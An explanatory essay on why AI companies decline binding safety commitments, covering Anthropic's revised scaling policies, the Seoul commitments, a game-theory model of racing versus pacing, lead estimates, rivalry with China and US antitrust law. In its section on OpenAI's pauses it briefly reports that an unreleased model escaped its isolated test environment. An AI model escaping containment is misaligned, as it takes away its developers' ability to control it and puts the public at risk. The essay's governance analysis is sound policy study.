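# Why AI companies decline binding safety commitments: competition, antitrust, liability and immature science

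## What AI companies have been asked to promise, and how they have answered

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and computer code, analyse images and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since 2023, campaign groups, governments and some of the companies' own employees have asked them to accept fixed limits on the models they train and release. The people asking worry that a sufficiently capable model could help a novice make a biological weapon, carry out serious cyberattacks, or act against its developers' intentions in ways the developers could not correct.

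AI companies have published safety policies and signed declarations at international summits, but they have mostly avoided limits that they could not lift on their own.

### What makes a commitment binding

A commitment is binding if breaking it has consequences that the company cannot waive by itself. Strong wording is not enough, because a company can write "must" into its own policy one year and delete it the next.

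An AI company might promise not to release a model that passes test X without safeguard Y. In this example, test X measures whether a model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon, so passing indicates danger, and safeguard Y is a filter that blocks such help. The promise can take five forms, listed here from loosest to tightest.

| Form | How the promise reads | Who can release the company |
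|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | "We aim to have safeguard Y ready before we release a model that passes test X." | The company, simply by missing the goal |
| Policy the company can rewrite | "Our policy is not to release a model that passes test X without safeguard Y." | The company, by publishing a new version |
| Promise checked by outsiders | "We will not release such a model without safeguard Y, and an independent auditor will report whether we kept to this." | The company, though the auditor may tell others |
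| Contract | "If we release such a model without safeguard Y, we owe our contract partner an agreed sum." | The contract partner |
| Statute | "No developer may release a model that passes test X without safeguard Y." | The legislature |

Only the contract and the statute fully meet the definition. An audit falls short because the company can usually change the rule the auditor checks against, and then there is no breach to report. A bad report does damage trust in the company and its reputation, and the company cannot cancel that damage.

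Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main document on catastrophic risk, combines goals, unilateral commitments and recommendations, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and describes them as "no hard commitments". It commits unilaterally to keeping certain existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. Stronger measures, such as security able to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, now appear only as recommendations for the whole industry.

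All of this remains a policy that Anthropic can rewrite, and it has often done so. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* page, begun in 2023, lists eight versions up to May 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and a new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid rushed and lower-quality testing. That may well have been sensible, but the company did not need anyone outside it to approve the change.

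People close to Anthropic disagree about whether such a policy counts as a commitment. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the policy's latest full rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, and accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that a promise one can change at any time is not a commitment. Karnofsky's defence is that the original design relied on embarrassment, because a company will work hard to avoid falling short of a standard it has publicly linked to safety. He credits the policy with pushing Anthropic's researchers to build better filters against weapons-related requests. A revisable policy can change what a company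 does while it is in force, but it is weakest when the company would lose the most by keeping it.

Companies can add outside checks to such a policy gradually. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) contains a detailed proposal for a contractual commitment. Each company would sign a separate contract with a shared auditor, who would run the tests and trigger a pause in development if a model failed. Felstead also considers a statute that would require developers to stop at specified levels of capability, but he sees no sign that one is imminent.

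Existing laws combine statutory duties with promises written largely by the companies. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* that California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, within thirty days of any material change, to publish the new text with a justification. The company still writes most of the promise and can weaken it if it gives its reasons.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

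A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, including OpenAI with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework. These documents contain most of the promises in dispute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the working part of a framework as an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will add certain protections or stop. The level of dangerous ability that triggers this response is called a capability threshold. Under the OpenAI framework that the report summarises, a model reaches the "High" level when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards and security controls in place. A model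 reaches the "Critical" level when it could open up unprecedented routes to such harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its protections meet a higher standard. Meta's framework at that time had a similar structure, with no release at "High" and an end to development at "Critical".

A company might set a threshold such as "could meaningfully help a novice build a weapon" and use a model's score on a set of laboratory questions as evidence of whether the model has reached it. The company can then loosen its promise without changing the threshold, by choosing a test less likely to show that the model has reached it or by interpreting an ambiguous result in its own favor. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. They add that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies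 comply, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six arrangements for governing AI, from courtroom sentencing software to EU law, and judged voluntary company commitments to have the weakest institutional design. Rost still included them because they govern the most capable systems in practice. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's, but it is hard to dispute the description of the design, in which the company drafts the rule, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

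### The 2023 pause letter and the 2024 Seoul commitments

The first widely noticed request for a fixed limit was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published on 22 March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange such a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

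The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, since the signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter also cited a statement by OpenAI that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. The signatories said that point had come.

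No lab paused. A company willing to pause had no agreement to sign that would also have bound its rivals, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter had proposed as a fallback.

Fourteen months later, on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the strongest promise is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep risks below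 those thresholds.

The rest of the text leaves the decision to stop with the company, although that sentence is a promise to stop when read alone. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and goes ahead if it judges that the remaining risk is low enough. The signers also reserved the right to change their approaches, given "the evolving state of the science", as long as they explained the changes publicly.

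Some who welcomed the commitments saw them as a step towards law. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio praised the promise to halt dangerous models and said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

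### Refusal, weaker words and missing enforcement

Companies have answered such requests in three ways, and the differences matter because only one of them looks like a "no".

Refusal is the plainest answer: asked in 2023 to stop training larger models for six months, every lab carried on.

It is harder to notice when a company accepts a commitment in weaker words. xAI's February 2025 framework used "would" for its commitments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that the August version introduced discretionary language in several places. The paper also cautions that a company may simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice, or may have learned that an early promise was badly designed, and that outsiders struggle to distinguish such changes from a retreat when the company doesn't explain them.

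Zhu measured how common the pattern is by tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, or 30% under a lenient one that gives credit for naming the general class of commitment. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, although it had promised at Seoul to explain such changes. The percentages call for some caution because a language model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a trivial softening the same as the loss of a central promise.

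AI companies have accepted some strongly worded safety commitments that carry no penalty for breaking them. In the White House accord of September 2026, leaders of major AI companies agreed to safety controls and independent audits, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The six companies in the accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). This would make the promise easier for outsiders to check, but a company could still withdraw.

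### Stated and inferred reasons

Companies give four main reasons for stopping short of binding limits. They argue that a company that holds back alone loses ground to less careful rivals without making the world safer, and that an agreement among companies to hold back may break competition law. They also say that breaking a fixed promise gives regulators, customers or investors grounds to sue, and that the science of testing models is too immature to show where to set a fixed limit.

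The companies or their staff have stated these reasons openly. A quotation can prove that someone gave a reason, but not that the reason decided the matter. The stated reason can also depend on who is speaking. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, its main justification was that rivals would not pause too, while Karnofsky, writing in his own name, put learning from design flaws first among his reasons.

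Observers infer some reasons from a company's conduct. Felstead's 2023 explanation, that no lab could be confident the others would follow, is a plausible inference. Critics most often infer commercial interest. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock-market listing. That establishes a motive but is weak evidence of the company's reason, because the same people had much the same financial interest when they adopted the stricter policy.

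A company's conduct supports a rival explanation over its stated reason only if the rival explanation would lead us to expect it and the stated reason would not. Zhu's study contains a small example. If companies omit changes from their announcements only because the writers do not know about every edit, they should omit weakened and strengthened commitments at similar rates. The announcements failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. This difference counts against simple oversight but does not establish concealment, since writers who just prefer to describe new features would produce it too.

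Better evidence comes from internal records made before a decision, or from cases in which the stated obstacle disappears. If a company declines a commitment because it fears its rivals, it should be more willing to accept a limit that a law would impose on all of them. If it also opposes such a law, its stated reason becomes less credible, unless it can point to a fault in that bill that would have made it object anyway.

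## Why companies say a limit kept alone would help less careful rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to hold back, citing competition as its reason. Its new safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), argues that society should care about the combined risk from every developer's models. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In Anthropic's view, the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research and benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe.

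This argument justifies refusing a unilateral limit only if a company that pauses alone would fall behind and the world would be worse off as a result. If the rivals that overtook it were just as careful, the company could fall far behind without the world becoming more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

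Roger Dearnaley illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers in the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, Anthropic could lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by stopping alone.

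The figures are only illustrative, but they show two weaknesses in the argument. First, the company is estimating its own superiority, and any rival can make the same calculation in its own favor. Second, the 60% may depend on whether Anthropic is racing. Without a strong competitor close behind, the others might take more care, and if that raised their chances above 80%, stopping would be the better choice.

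### What Anthropic promised before and after February 2026

Until February, Anthropic worked under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which it described as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Each capability threshold had a matching set of protections, called an AI Safety Level, and Anthropic was supposed to pause if those protections were not ready in time.

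Anthropic had always allowed itself an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. Under the much broader second version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was passing or about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then make the case to the US government for action.

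Anthropic rewrote the policy even though the old version already had this exit. Williams and Freund point out that using the exit would have given the company a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if it added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred a policy that was honest about this to a stricter one that the company would not follow. Some critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise.

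In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and turned some stronger requirements into recommendations. In its announcement, Anthropic also mentioned ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and protections that no company could build alone. It cited a report in which the research institute RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". That difficulty would remain even if every rival cooperated. Because nobody can yet build such protections, a company that promised to pause until it had them would be committing to an indefinite pause.

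The policy rewrite matters most when Anthropic knows little about its rivals. The old policy required strict protections unless Anthropic had evidence that a rival was careless. The new policy sets weaker protections by default, and Anthropic has to do more only if it has evidence about its rivals. Companies seldom know much about each other's unreleased models, so the weaker protections will often apply.

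Anthropic still promises to do more in three situations, which it lists in an appendix on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What would stop the promise applying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
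| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary | A single competitor lacks strong safeguards, or Anthropic has too little evidence about it |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay | The safeguard would cost Anthropic more than it cost the competitor |

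Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a demanding definition of "highly capable". Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress must be running at twice its earlier rate, with automated research a plausible cause.

Anthropic may cross that line soon. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's estimate covers a narrower set of abilities than Anthropic's definition, so it does not show that the company has already crossed the line. If Anthropic does cross it, the promise to delay while in the lead may have little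 effect, because close competitors would probably have similar models soon afterwards.

In a sentence added in April and kept in the newest version, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three situations. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification, and it does not commit the company to pausing. But Anthropic has since acted in this spirit without waiting for rivals to slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

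Anthropic will therefore hold back alone for a period that it chooses and can end, but it refuses to promise in advance to hold back for as long as safety requires, whatever its rivals do. The competitive argument is much stronger against such an open-ended promise than against a short delay.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word the same reservation

OpenAI adopted a competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

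OpenAI's policy keeps strict safeguards as the default, and fear of being overtaken is not enough to change that. Having to stay more protective than a rival is a weak constraint, because if OpenAI's protections scored 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's scored 2, OpenAI could fall to 3 and still meet it. The main obstacle to such a cut is then OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. It can more easily judge the added risk acceptable once a dangerous model is widely available, because a second one adds less risk than the first.

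Google DeepMind uses looser wording in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends some protections to the whole industry, arguing that they would do little for society if only some developers adopted them. It says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. Unlike OpenAI's condition, this one does not require a rival to release anything first.

OpenAI has more recently emphasised the role of governments, arguing in June 2026 that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November it proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improved, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发*, 2026).

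### A two-company example

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, can each either race or pace, which means limiting how fast they improve their models. The payoffs below are invented and combine everything a company cares about, including profit, influence and safety. Alder's payoff comes first in each cell.

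| | Birch paces | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch paces, Alder gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for Alder either way, so game theorists say it dominates. Birch faces the same choice, so both companies race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had paced.

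A promise to pace doesn't help if either company can secretly break it. Suppose, then, that when Alder cheats, Birch finds out with probability q and starts racing too. Alder gets 1 if Birch catches it and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff from cheating is:

1 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Honest pacing gives Alder 3, which is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4q, or q ≥ 1/2. So if the companies have at least an even chance of catching each other, they can keep to the agreement out of self-interest.

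This assumes that Birch discovers the cheating early enough to cancel Alder's head start. If Birch is slower and Alder still ends up with 2, cheating is worth 5 − 3q, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 2/3. If Alder ends up with 3, cheating is deterred only if detection is certain.

Detection also cannot create trust between companies that lack it. If Alder expects Birch to cheat, racing from the start gives Alder a payoff of 1, while pacing gives it an expected payoff of only q. This is because a pacing Alder gets 1 if it catches Birch in time and 0 if it doesn't. Both companies could therefore keep racing even with excellent monitoring, because each expects the other to.

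Anthropic doubts that companies could detect cheating easily. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", it wrote in June 2026 (quoted in Quartz, 2026), adding that whoever continued while others paused could inherit the lead. To address this, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company. Anthropic has begun to do this with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This makes it easier for rivals to trust Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals until they admit evaluators too.

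The example changes if a company that races alone also fears causing a catastrophe. Suppose this fear lowers its payoff from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same. If Birch paces, Alder now gets 3 by pacing and only 2 by racing. If Birch races, Alder still does better by racing. Alder therefore wants to do whatever Birch does, a situation that game theorists call an assurance game.

Assurance can now be enough without any punishment for cheating, because a company that trusts its rival to pace has no reason to cheat. If Alder thinks Birch will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p to Alder and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Alder should therefore pace if p is at least 1/2.

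Some people at the companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that survival requires coordination to slow down, according to Axios. However, the payoff from winning the race falls only if a company fears its own model. If Alder thinks that Birch's model would be dangerous but its own would be safe, winning still looks attractive to Alder.

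Having more rivals makes assurance harder. Suppose Alder has seven rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of pacing, and one racer would spoil the arrangement. The chance that all seven pace is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which is just too low for Alder to pace. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards has a similar weakness, since it depends on strong evidence about all of them.

The competitive argument also depends on a company getting 0 if it paces alone. If Alder got 2 for pacing alone, it would pace in the second version of the example whatever Birch did. How much a company loses by pacing alone depends on how long leads last, how much safeguards cost, and whether customers and staff reward the company that uses them.

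### How long leads last and whether companies can recover them

Amodei estimated in November 2026 that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Other estimates of the Chinese gap are shorter. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models as of 3 December. Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the open-weight gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

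These figures measure different things. Raschka compared publicly available models, and a company's best unreleased model may be further ahead. But all the estimated gaps are short enough to support part of the competitive argument. If a company withholds a dangerous ability, an open-weight developer may release something similar within months, possibly with few protections. The delay could still be useful if software companies or governments spent those months preparing.

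Short leads also weaken the argument. If followers can usually catch up within months, a company that pauses should be able to as well. A pause would cause lasting harm mainly if leads grow, for example because the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster. METR's findings at Anthropic make that more plausible than it was a year ago, although they do not show that a leader would extend its lead over rivals who also use AI for research.

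OpenAI's pauses are a partial test of whether a company that limits itself alone helps less careful rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In late November, Amodei still described the leading US companies as only a few months apart.

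OpenAI evidently could stop for a time without dropping out of the leading group. This is weaker evidence that it could stop for long. OpenAI also may not have been slowing down alone, since Anthropic was delaying some of its own work that autumn.

### What safeguards and delays have cost

Anthropic says it put its Level 3 protections in place alone and at "reasonable costs". These protections include stronger security and software filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's pause commitment was in force at the time, so the company could keep a unilateral promise and stay competitive at that level. Its case for dropping the promise is that it expects future protections to be far more demanding.

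Delays put a company at a different kind of disadvantage. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. It had also limited its own employees' use of a model while it strengthened monitoring. A company that delays a release loses sales, and if it also limits internal use, it loses some of the model's help with research.

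Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" given how close the companies are. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

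Both could be right. A six-week delay may matter a great deal for the date of one model, but Anthropic's other research continues during the delay and can speed up later models. The delay therefore probably shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, and it also added less than six weeks for safety work.

One commenter on LessWrong suspected that the delay had little effect on Anthropic's work, since the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Public information is not enough to confirm or rule this out. Yicai reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety-related work, which would be a real sacrifice even if the delay came at a convenient time.

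Lifland estimated a larger effect from another of Anthropic's measures. The company plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's median estimate is that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. So far, Anthropic has described the waiting period only as an experiment.

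Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. A share price can rise for many reasons, so this hardly shows that investors wanted a delay, but it does count against the idea that any voluntary slowdown will frighten them away.

### Whether safety attracts staff and customers

If careful companies attract better staff and more customers, competition could push safety standards up. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

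There is some evidence for this beyond Amodei's own account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's first framework within months, and some companies later introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. Government pressure probably helped too, particularly through the Seoul commitments. Zhu's count of weakened commitments suggests that companies have been more willing to adopt a framework than to keep it strict.

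In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, raises another problem with the recruitment evidence. People who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in. Rivals could then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. The effect on rivals might still be good, but it would be weaker evidence of what staff really want.

Customers may dislike a company's delays even if they like its filters. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both spoken in favour of pacing, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that some of their startup customers were worried. A business building products on these models has good reason to want steady improvement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that a greater focus on safety would have a downside, but thought it worth accepting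 to maintain confidence in US companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026).

The race to the top also complicates Anthropic's strategy. Amodei believes a company has more influence when it leads, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also says the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that Anthropic needs to be first. If it could keep most of its influence from second place, the world would lose much less from a modest unilateral slowdown than people who make the competitive argument assume.

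### Rivalry with China

Amodei extends the argument to countries. He opposes stopping AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic has also said that a credible slowdown would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

Rivalry with China is a stronger argument against pausing the whole US industry than against limiting one company. If Anthropic stopped alone, it might lose business to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but both would still be ahead of Chinese developers, so the United States would not lose its lead as a result.

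Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US lead over China is large enough for the whole industry to take reasonable precautions, and that the country has other ways to restrain China. The main one is to limit China's access to the advanced chips needed to train and run models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

A calculation shows how much difference chip controls could make. Suppose US developers are nine months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue at the full earlier speed. China catches up after 18 months. In that time, US developers make the progress they would have made in nine months at the earlier speed, so the slowdown gives them nine extra months for safety work. If chip controls hold Chinese developers to three quarters of the earlier speed, they take 36 months to catch up, and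 the slowdown gives US developers 18 extra months.

The speeds are invented, and Chinese developers can also catch up by training their models on US models' answers or by stealing the US models. Amodei said that the six-week delay was partly meant to improve security around Anthropic's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Using a delay this way could help preserve the US lead, because anyone who steals the weights gets the model's abilities immediately.

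People disagree about how much time safety work needs. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the US lead. He later estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. It would therefore be difficult to gain the full two years without slowing China through chip controls or an agreement, and his plan includes both.

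Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any US lead would last. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China's government proved determined to race anyway, he would have US developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

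## Whether competition law forbids rivals to agree on a slowdown

If holding back alone only helps a company's rivals, the natural answer is for all of them to hold back together. In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead warns that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against such a deal. US competition law, known as antitrust law, treats an agreement between rivals to limit what they supply as one of the most serious violations, and judges may refuse to consider the argument that the limit makes people safer.

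Competition law is an obstacle mainly when AI companies promise each other to stop. A company can still pause on its own, and rivals have considerable room to test models together and share safety research.

### Why there must be an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must show an agreement between at least two independent companies.

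Alder and Birch, the two invented companies from the payoff example, could act in parallel without agreeing. Alder might announce a pause, and Birch might read the news and decide that it can now pause too. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts have declined to treat this kind of tacit coordination as a violation. If their executives instead speak on the phone and each promises to stop if the other does, they have an agreement, even if nobody writes it down. In a criminal case the agreement is itself the offence, so the two companies could break the law before either cancels a training run.

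It is harder to say whether public statements amount to an agreement. A company that publishes a promise to pause if others do has not yet agreed to anything with its rivals. But if they then publish matching promises, a plaintiff could argue that they have accepted an offer. Chatbot subscribers alleged something similar in a lawsuit in September 2026.

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks OpenAI could probably stop competing without legal trouble, because it can do that alone. But it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, and the two would then have an agreement that one of them stops competing, which can be enough to break competition law.

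### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts interpret section 1 as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains somebody and a literal reading would outlaw most business. They have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

In most cases courts apply the rule of reason, under which a judge or jury studies the market and weighs the agreement's harms and benefits to competition. For a few kinds of agreement they apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without hearing its justification. If three cement makers agree to each produce 20% less, a court won't consider whether cement had been too cheap. Agreements to fix prices or divide up customers usually get the same treatment.

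A joint pause looks a lot like the cement makers' deal. Rivals agree to stop developing or releasing a product, and customers get less of it or get it later. The companies' motive is different, but the U.S. Supreme Court has said that "good motives will not validate an otherwise anticompetitive practice".

The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output under the per se rule because such limits are so likely to harm competition. The case concerned a college sports association that limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead, because sport cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules, such as the size of the field and who may play, but it still found the association's limits unlawful.

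AI companies would struggle to use the same exception. They already sell models without any agreement to limit development, so they cannot easily argue that the product depends on one. Their case might be stronger for a future model so dangerous that nobody would release it without common safeguards, since agreeing on those safeguards could put more products on the market.

Felstead also mentions that courts may hesitate to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have never seen before. The *NCAA* decision gives this only weak support. The Court said that inexperience was not its reason for applying the rule of reason, and added in a footnote that limits on price and output are generally suspect enough to condemn without studying an industry's special features.

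### The engineers who said that competition was dangerous

Even under the rule of reason, AI companies might not be allowed to argue that a pause prevents disasters, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

The society had 69,000 members, and its code of ethics barred them from quoting a price to a potential client who had not yet chosen an engineer. The government sued in 1972. The society argued that engineers who had to compete on price would skimp on design work and produce structures that endangered the public. The trial court never examined whether this was true.

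The Supreme Court held that it didn't need to decide whether competition was harmful, as the society argued, because Congress had settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. An industry that believes it needs an exception has to ask Congress for one, as farmers' cooperatives and insurers had successfully done.

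The Court's presumption that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, may not hold for catastrophic AI risk. It is plausible for a client who wants a bridge to stay up. But a customer who buys an AI coding assistant has much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers from an engineered epidemic, and the people at risk have no bargain with the AI company. Felstead suggests that a court might therefore be more charitable to a monitored pause.

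This difference is real in economic terms, but it may not matter much in law. A badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court expressly considered products that harm "the public at large", such as aircraft parts and drugs. It thought that exempting dangerous goods would amount to repealing the statute. On that reasoning, a greater danger gives Congress a stronger reason to act but does not allow judges to act in its place.

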